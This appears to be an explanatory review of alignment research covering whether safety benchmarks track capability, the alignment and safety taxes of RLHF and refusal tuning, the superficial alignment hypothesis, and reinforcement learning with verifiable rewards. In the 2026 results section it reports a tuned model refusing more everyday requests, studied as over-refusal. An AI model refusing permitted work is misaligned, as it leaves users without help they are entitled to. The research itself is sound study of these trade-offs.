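This goes too far, particularly for Chatbot Arena. A correlation of 62.1 percent accounts for only about 39 percent of the variation in ranks, and with 26 models its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 31 to 81 percent. All the models in this analysis had been tuned as chat assistants, but they ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, so they probably differed much more in capability than in alignment to user intent. Comparisons that vary the tuning show that preference and capability can diverge. Labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a far larger GPT-3, and the Tülu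 model's preference score fell sharply while its exam score barely moved.

Their results are still a good reason not to treat a higher preference score as proof of better alignment when the models also differ in capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that researchers design measures that exclude capability.

Ren and colleagues' best example of such a measure concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 90 percent confident scores 0.09. One that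 is right 60 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident scores a worse 0.24, although both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the correlation was 20.1 percent for a measure that only compares confidence with accuracy.

A single correlation can be unstable, though. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated with its MMLU score at 0.85 in the first nine models, but at only 0.16 in 20. In the same 20 models, average accuracy over both kinds of record correlated with MMLU at 0.71. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability therefore depends on which models researchers test and which score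 they report.

A strong correlation with capability isn't necessarily a flaw in a safety test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may rightly count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. Ren and colleagues likewise accept that the large negative correlation for weapons knowledge reflects a real risk that grows with capability.

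Another approach is to alter one model's behaviour and see which scores change. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests giving a model different personality traits. If its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same, the safety test is probably measuring something other than capability, though the result doesn't show what. This approach seems more informative than comparing different models, because the base model and most of its training stay fixed.

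### Why safety scores need a capability baseline

Tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer, which makes its safety score hard to interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned four small Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless tasks and measured accuracy on the four tasks with checkable answers, including ARC and GSM8K. They also gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and counted the harmful responses using Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content.

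After tuning on ARC, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B got 86.9 percent of the science questions right, up from 78.2 percent. Llama Guard classified 48.7 percent of its responses to harmful requests as harmful, up from 27.0 percent. Tuning on harmless questions appears to have made the model much less safe.

But when the researchers read responses from an ARC-tuned version of this model, they found that most were incoherent, often just a single character. The tuning had taught the model to answer with one letter, and it did so even when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard classified many of these responses as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do something dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was counting a lack of capability as a lack of safety. They recommend always reporting how coherent the responses are, which they measured by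 how well another language model, GPT-2, could predict the text.

They also argue that researchers should choose tuning settings to reach a capability goal and then compare safety. Their results for SafeLoRA, a method that limits tuning in order to preserve safety, show why this matters. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B tuned on school mathematics:

| Tuning method | How they chose the settings | Accuracy | Harmful responses |
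|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Highest accuracy | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA | Fewest harmful responses | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA | Highest accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A researcher who reported only harmful responses would choose the second version and miss that it loses almost 19 points of accuracy. The third version is nearly as safe and loses less than one point.

Two safety tests can give opposite results, and measuring capability doesn't show which one to trust. After tuning on the same mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original model to the requests in SORRY-Bench, but more to those in BeaverTails-Intent. Llama Guard judged the responses to both, so the difference came from the choice of requests.

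## Does tuning for alignment make a model less capable?

Alignment tuning can lower a model's scores on tasks unrelated to the tuning's purpose. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. After RLHF, GPT-3 was worse at translating from French and at answering questions about a passage, although labelers liked its responses much better.

### What RLHF cost GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public language tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

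| Task | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (word overlap) | None | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | 4 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or comparing (word overlap) | None | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | 4 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | None | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | 15 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
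| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (% correct) | None | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | 15 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether one text follows from another (% correct) | None | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| | 15 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's SQuADv2 score by 21 points and its translation score by 15 when the prompt had no examples, but it raised the RTE score by 14 points.

To reduce the loss of capability, OpenAI mixed the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning. For each small batch, training combined an update based on the reward model's scores with one based on predicting pretraining text. OpenAI used about 2 million pretraining examples, eight times the number of reinforcement-learning responses, and this doubled the training time.

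This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues say that performance on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation still lagged. With four examples in the prompt, though, the largest model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points on DROP. It evidently could still do most of these tasks, but often didn't when given only the instruction. Translation remained 3 BLEU behind even with 15 examples, which may be a small but real loss of ability.

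Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations was enough to produce most of that decline, even without reinforcement learning. The model trained this way scored 15.8 on DROP with no examples in the prompt.

### Why a stronger penalty didn't fix it

Ouyang and colleagues tried to reverse the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 by strengthening RLHF's existing penalty for drifting from the starting model. They raised it to as much as 100 times its usual strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but performance on both tasks never fully recovered, and the reward model's scores fell a lot. Pretraining updates, at a suitable weight, reversed the losses with only a small drop in reward.

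A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts. Customers rarely ask questions like the one in DROP about the ages of a city's residents, so the penalty can keep the model's stories and advertisements close to what they were while allowing changes in how the model handles such questions. Pretraining text covers a much wider range, so training on it counteracts those changes directly. A strong penalty also limits the changes that labelers want. Ouyang and colleagues similarly conclude that the pretraining data was critical.

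The protection did not last when they trained the small model for twice as long. Its scores on both tasks began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Anthropic's larger models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models became much less accurate. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no examples and stayed about the same when it included examples. They call these gains "alignment bonuses" and warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

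Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was even larger and lost accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark Anthropic also used. Anthropic's models had no separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and didn't need pretraining updates. Anthropic's multiple-choice prompts listed the answer choices, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Anthropic also collected its feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large models better.

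The two companies also mostly tested different things. Anthropic's average didn't include translation or DROP, where OpenAI's losses were among the largest. The claim that alignment had "essentially no cost to performance" therefore seems too broad, though it fits the tests Anthropic ran. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, was the most effective remedy they tested, but a slight loss remained.

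### GPT-4's exam scores and its confidence

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a similar comparison. The base model averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and after RLHF it averaged 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed more. The score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7 to 63.3 percent, while the score on the SAT writing section fell from 90.9 to 84.1 percent. Some of this is probably chance, since the chemistry scores fit an exam of 60 questions, on which the gain would be seven questions. The comparison leaves out written answers because OpenAI thought its method of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions.

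RLHF made GPT-4's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can damage calibration even when accuracy improves. On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen option. Suppose a base model gives 70 percent to its favourite option on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. If tuning raises each of those probabilities to 99 percent, the model still chooses the same options and gets 70 right, but its confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

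Reinforcement learning could have this effect because a model gets more reward by always giving the answer that scores best. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to tests that score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing.

Alignment tuning doesn't always harm calibration, however. *SuperHF* (2023) measured calibration on MMLU using versions of LLaMA. RLHF applied directly to LLaMA reduced the calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. RLHF applied to an instruction-tuned version raised the error to 0.0102, still below the original LLaMA's. An alternative method based on repeated supervised training lowered the instruction-tuned model's error to 0.0050.

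### Four reasons for a lower score

A drop in a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but doesn't use it, and the two problems need different remedies.

| What changed | Why the score falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The model can no longer work out the answer | Good prompts, worked examples and light tuning all fail to restore it |
| More refusals | The model declines questions it could answer | Count refusals, then compare both models on questions that both answer |
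| Different format | The scoring program misses or penalises a correct answer | Read the responses, or show the model the expected format |
| Less variety | Repeated attempts are too similar | Compare one attempt with many, using the best sampling settings for each model |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends some of these checks. If a few examples in the prompt bring back a lost ability, tuning has suppressed it without erasing it. The guide uses "alignment tax" only for suppression and calls erasure "catastrophic forgetting". Most of the research uses "alignment tax" for any loss, including the losses that RLHF caused on SQuADv2, which four examples in the prompt didn't undo.

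Refusals can lower a model's score without affecting the quality of the answers it does give. If a model used to get 80 of 100 questions right, and now refuses 5 and gets 76 of the other 95 right, the user gets four fewer correct answers, but the model is still right 80 percent of the time when it answers.

Base models don't reliably follow a chat layout, so a test written for chat assistants understates what they can do and may hide a loss of capability from tuning. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) therefore avoided chat prompts when comparing base and tuned models. It also points out that the published tuned models have usually had instruction tuning, safety filtering and format training as well as RLHF, so the comparison can't show which of these caused a difference.

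### When every attempt looks the same

Less variety may not show up in a test that allows one attempt per question. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, a base model might have a 50 percent chance of solving each one on any attempt, while a tuned model always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50 percent on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the tuned model still solves only one. Variety is also useful in itself, such as when someone wants 20 different story ideas.

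Bai and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the entropy of a model's output, concentrating probability on fewer continuations. Their tuned models were less than a tenth as likely as the original models to finish a sentence like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". On a reworded test, the large tuned models had gender biases very similar to those of ordinary language models sampled at a lower temperature.

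Ouyang and colleagues' bias tests also give some evidence about variety in model output. On the sentences about gender and occupation, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT with pretraining updates both had an average entropy of about 0.74. The average was only 0.618 for the model tuned with RLHF alone and 0.503 for the one with only supervised fine-tuning. Supervised tuning can therefore narrow a model's output at least as much as reinforcement learning does, and the pretraining updates seem to have preserved both variety and test scores. But a choice between two given sentences is a very limited measure of how varied a model's writing is.

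A narrower output doesn't always lower scores over many attempts. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to a 52-billion-parameter model that they had already tuned on Python code. The RLHF model solved more HumanEval problems than the original at every number of attempts from 1 to 100, with the best temperature chosen for each number. The gains were modest, and prompting the original model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

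### The safety tax on reasoning models

Much of the recent research concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train a model to reason first and then train it to refuse harmful requests. The resulting loss of reasoning performance is called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change as

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

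where $J_r$ is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is its parameters before safety tuning, and $\theta$ is its parameters afterwards. There is a tax if $\Delta_r$ is negative.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax* using s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on a Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every response had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the reasoning was long. They tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and 1,000 new harmful requests.

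| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful responses but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left about half of the harmful responses.

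It isn't clear how much ability the model lost. DirectRefusal always shows the same brief reasoning, so the model may have learned to reason only briefly about everything, including mathematics. That would be a change of format, though one with serious consequences, and a small amount of tuning on long solutions might reverse it.

Huang and colleagues found similar losses on GPQA in two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point but improved its safety little, reducing harmful responses from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful responses rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

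They conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for them one after the other. The LIMO result doesn't really fit this, since the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. All the experiments also used supervised fine-tuning on narrow data, which may have caused much of the damage.

### Making a smaller change

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a gentler method on the same DirectRefusal data. A language model's parameters are mostly arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix $W$ independently. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves $W$ alone and adds a restricted change to it:

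$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, ordinary tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 10,000.

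Earlier research had suggested that refusal depends on only one or a few directions inside a model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that ordinary safety tuning changed a 14-billion-parameter model along many more directions. The changes had an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers. They suspected that the unnecessary changes interfered with reasoning.

One study compared ordinary tuning with LoRA on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using tests of mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as ordinary tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, and a rank of 1 was enough to do this. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the AIME mathematics test, while the smallest model improved on some tests.

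This is strong evidence that learning to refuse doesn't require a large loss of reasoning, at least in models of this size. It also suggests that the survey is wrong to define the safety tax as a loss that tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. However, LoRA didn't work well when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to use it to preserve an instruction-tuned model's instruction following. Their theory, based on a simplified mathematical model, predicts that LoRA protects complex abilities better than simple ones, and they think reasoning is more complex than instruction following.

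*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning during safety tuning. It also cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off. DirectRefusal's reasoning was short too, so length alone probably doesn't explain the 31-point loss.

### Results from 2026

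The most encouraging recent result comes from OpenAI. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model that got the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and no worse on four tests of capability and instruction following:

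| Test | Usual data | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains on mathematics and instruction following could be due to chance. More importantly, both models had already been through other post-training, so the comparison shows only how adding this alignment data affected capability, not the effect of all alignment tuning.

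The new model refused more often. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, or about one extra refusal in every 83 conversations. On the alignment tests, they rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent, although many of those tests include requests that a model should refuse. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the responses where neither model refused, the new model still scored better on 19 of 20 alignment tests.

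Other 2026 results are harder to interpret. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports that adding one component to its safety training raised scores on all four reasoning benchmarks it used. Both models compared were safety-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether either lost ability relative to the original. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) checked for losses only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction following, and acknowledges that its methods may have harmed abilities it didn't measure. Testing InstructGPT on HellaSwag alone, for example, would have missed its losses in translation.

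*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that some of the capability loss from alignment tuning has little to do with alignment. In its experiments on versions of a model from partway through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered average performance on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics left it essentially unchanged. Fine-tuning on narrow data may cause a similar loss whatever the data is for. Reinforcement learning can also lower performance. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, the model tuned with RLHF alone did much worse on SQuADv2 than the model with only supervised tuning.

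### Why the tax matters for adoption

Ouyang and colleagues worried that people might not adopt an alignment method with a high alignment tax. If tuning makes a model worse at tasks people care about, they have a reason to use an unaligned model instead. OpenAI wanted to avoid creating that incentive for future, highly capable systems, and presented InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF could have a low alignment tax.

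Most of its customers at the time already had reason to prefer the tuned model, because few of their prompts asked questions about a given text, the kind of task tested by SQuADv2 and DROP, where the tuned model did worse. Bai and colleagues went further and saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment tuning, because the tuned ones were easier to use.

The argument is stronger for safety tuning. A student who wants help with mathematics gains nothing from a model's refusal to help someone else build a weapon, but would notice a 31-point drop in accuracy. Even a small drop gives that student some reason to prefer a model without the safety training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop reinforcement learning when the drop in capability passes an acceptable limit, typically 2 to 5 percent on MMLU. A developer who followed this advice would end up with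 a less aligned model whenever the drop was large, even if nobody had decided against alignment.

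## Does tuning add capability or bring out what is there?

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the model could learn only a limited amount from tuning compared with pretraining, because tuning used less than 2 percent as much compute and data.

The share of compute is about right, at 65 petaflop/s-days for tuning against 3,640 for pretraining, but it doesn't show whether tuning adds capability. OpenAI pretrained its 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 from scratch with less than half the compute used for tuning, and that model learned a good deal of English. The comparison is a little unfair, because a larger model needs more compute per token, so the tuning covered much less text. But even a little text can add something new. A model can learn a school's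 new phone number from one sentence repeated often enough in training, and no prompt would have brought that number out beforehand.

The 2 percent figure therefore makes it unlikely that labelers taught GPT-3 a new language or much science, but it can't rule out smaller additions, such as a skill the model almost had. To find those, researchers have to compare what models can do before and after tuning.

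### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind IFEval, generalised OpenAI's idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can imitate helpful answers, but also forum arguments, advertisements and lists of exercises. If tuning only has to steer it towards the helpful answers, a small set of examples should be enough.

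"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it a style of response. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a research dataset. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. As with InstructGPT, the model's responses improved during tuning even as it got worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen.

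Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65 percent of the time and GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 percent of cases. The most informative comparison was with a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which usually did worse than LIMA. Both had the same base, so the difference must come from the tuning, and a larger dataset didn't guarantee a better assistant. In a separate experiment, tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind did not make it more helpful, as judged by ChatGPT.

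LIMA's training data contained no conversations of more than one exchange. In ten test conversations, 15 of its 42 replies failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 longer conversations to the training data, only 1 of 46 failed. A model could hardly learn how conversation works from 30 examples, so LIMA probably had most of that ability already.

LIMA's results are good evidence that a strong base model needs little tuning to become a pleasant assistant, but weaker evidence about capability in general. The test prompts came from Reddit and from the researchers' own interests, and a rating of overall helpfulness can level off while a model is still improving at, say, mathematics. The people who wrote the training and test prompts had also been in contact beforehand, so they shared some assumptions. A thousand examples didn't make LIMA reliable, either. It responded safely to only 6 of 10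 prompts with malicious intent, and its developers acknowledged that an unlucky sample could produce a weak answer.

### Prompting alone, and the critics

Other researchers have got base models to follow instructions without any tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes URIAL, a method by Lin and colleagues that uses a carefully designed prompt to explain the task and give a few examples. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model was already capable after pretraining of whatever it does in response.

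Researchers have raised two main objections to the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took it to mean that performance should stop rising after a small amount of tuning, but found that on many tasks it keeps rising for much longer. Another group tuned only a model's output layer, the last step that turns its internal calculations into token probabilities, and found that this wasn't enough for school mathematics. They concluded that reasoning takes more than superficial knowledge.

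LIMA and its critics may both be right, because they measured different things. A thousand examples can be enough to achieve most of the possible improvement on everyday requests, but far too few to gain the last 20 points on a mathematics test. The original hypothesis doesn't define how well a model must do something to count as having the capability.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis so that the required performance is part of it. Suppose we want a program that answers school mathematics problems with 90 percent accuracy. Written from nothing, it would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program can call on a language model, it may need little more than a good prompt. The length of the shortest such program measures how much information is still missing from the model:

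$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score we want, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to them. The restated hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a model need only a short program once we have a pretrained model.

No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs of three kinds. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples on which the program tuned the model before answering, and some contained a small set of LoRA parameters. The length of each program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

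Some of the programs were tiny. With a minimal prompt, none of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 percent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent. Another of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

They then compared pretrained and post-trained versions of two smaller models. To reach its best score, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes for GSM8K and 3 megabytes for IFEval. For the post-trained models, making the program larger than about a kilobyte made little difference. This fits the idea of unlocking very well, because post-training made the same performance much easier to reach.

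But post-training also raised the best score they could get. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, that score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval. The model's post-training data amounted to less than half a percent of its pretraining tokens. If post-training caused these gains, a tiny share of the data had a large effect, and OpenAI's inference from the 2 percent looks even weaker.

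There are reasons to be careful with both results:

- The post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the shorter programs.
- In most of their experiments, "pretrained" means the end of the first training stage. If that was also true here, some of SmolLM3's gain may come from the 3.2 trillion tokens of further training between that stage and post-training.
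- Some of the lengths are probably far too high. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score before post-training took a program of 6.2 gigabytes, which is about the size of all its parameters. The compressed tuning data takes up only about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the tuning should be more than a thousand times shorter.

A short program also doesn't always mean that the ability was already there, because the definition ignores how long the program runs. The rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a small file, and a computer that runs it for long enough can reach champion level by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did. The computer didn't have that ability before it ran the file. The difference between information and computation matters for reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of computation while adding very little data.

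### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning a main route to higher capability. Their developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program scores the response 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. RLVR needs no labelers or reward model. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the standard method for eliciting strong step-by-step reasoning, but notes that it works only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

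The most common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero (in practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model then learns nothing from that problem.

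RLVR can raise scores quickly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied it to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. 150 training steps raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 34.5 to 74.4 percent. Some of that gain probably comes from better formatting, because they gave the base model no worked examples and found that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses without them.

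### What 256 attempts can reveal

To find out whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers usually make a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

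The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 252 ways to pick 5 of the 10, and 56 of them include only wrong attempts, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78 percent. Pass@1 is 20 percent.

Pass@1 measures how often the model is right, while pass@256 is closer to a count of the problems it can solve at all. If RLVR only makes correct answers more frequent, the first should rise and the second should stay where it was. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and on 821 harder problems from Omni-MATH:

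| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the model was right almost three times as often after 450 training steps, but it solved about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and also on coding and on math problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 with enough attempts. The RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23.

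They concluded that RLVR doesn't give a model fundamentally new reasoning abilities and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because the narrowing became clear only with longer training. After 150 steps, the losses on Omni-MATH come to about seven problems, and the model did slightly better than its base on MATH500. All six RLVR algorithms they compared beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, though by no more than 1.2 points.

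A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for 5 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain the overall result, although the AIME check was very small.

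They also measured how much probability the base model gave to the RLVR model's solutions, to test whether it would have written them itself. The base model gave them about as much probability as its own more typical responses. This supports their conclusion, but the test covered only two problems.

### Evidence that RLVR can go further

An unchanged pass@256 can hide gains, because a model may learn to solve some problems and forget how to solve others. Suppose training has these effects on three problems:

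| | Chance per attempt, before | Chance per attempt, after |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Problem C | 0% | 5% |
| Average pass@1 | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| Average pass@256 | 66.5% | 66.7% |

The average at 256 attempts hardly moves, yet the model can now solve problem C. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found this kind of exchange, in which some problems became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, so if they used it, some of these problems must have produced a success later in training.

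*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k itself. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. This change is sensible for mathematics but matters less for code, where a program can hardly pass all its tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code.

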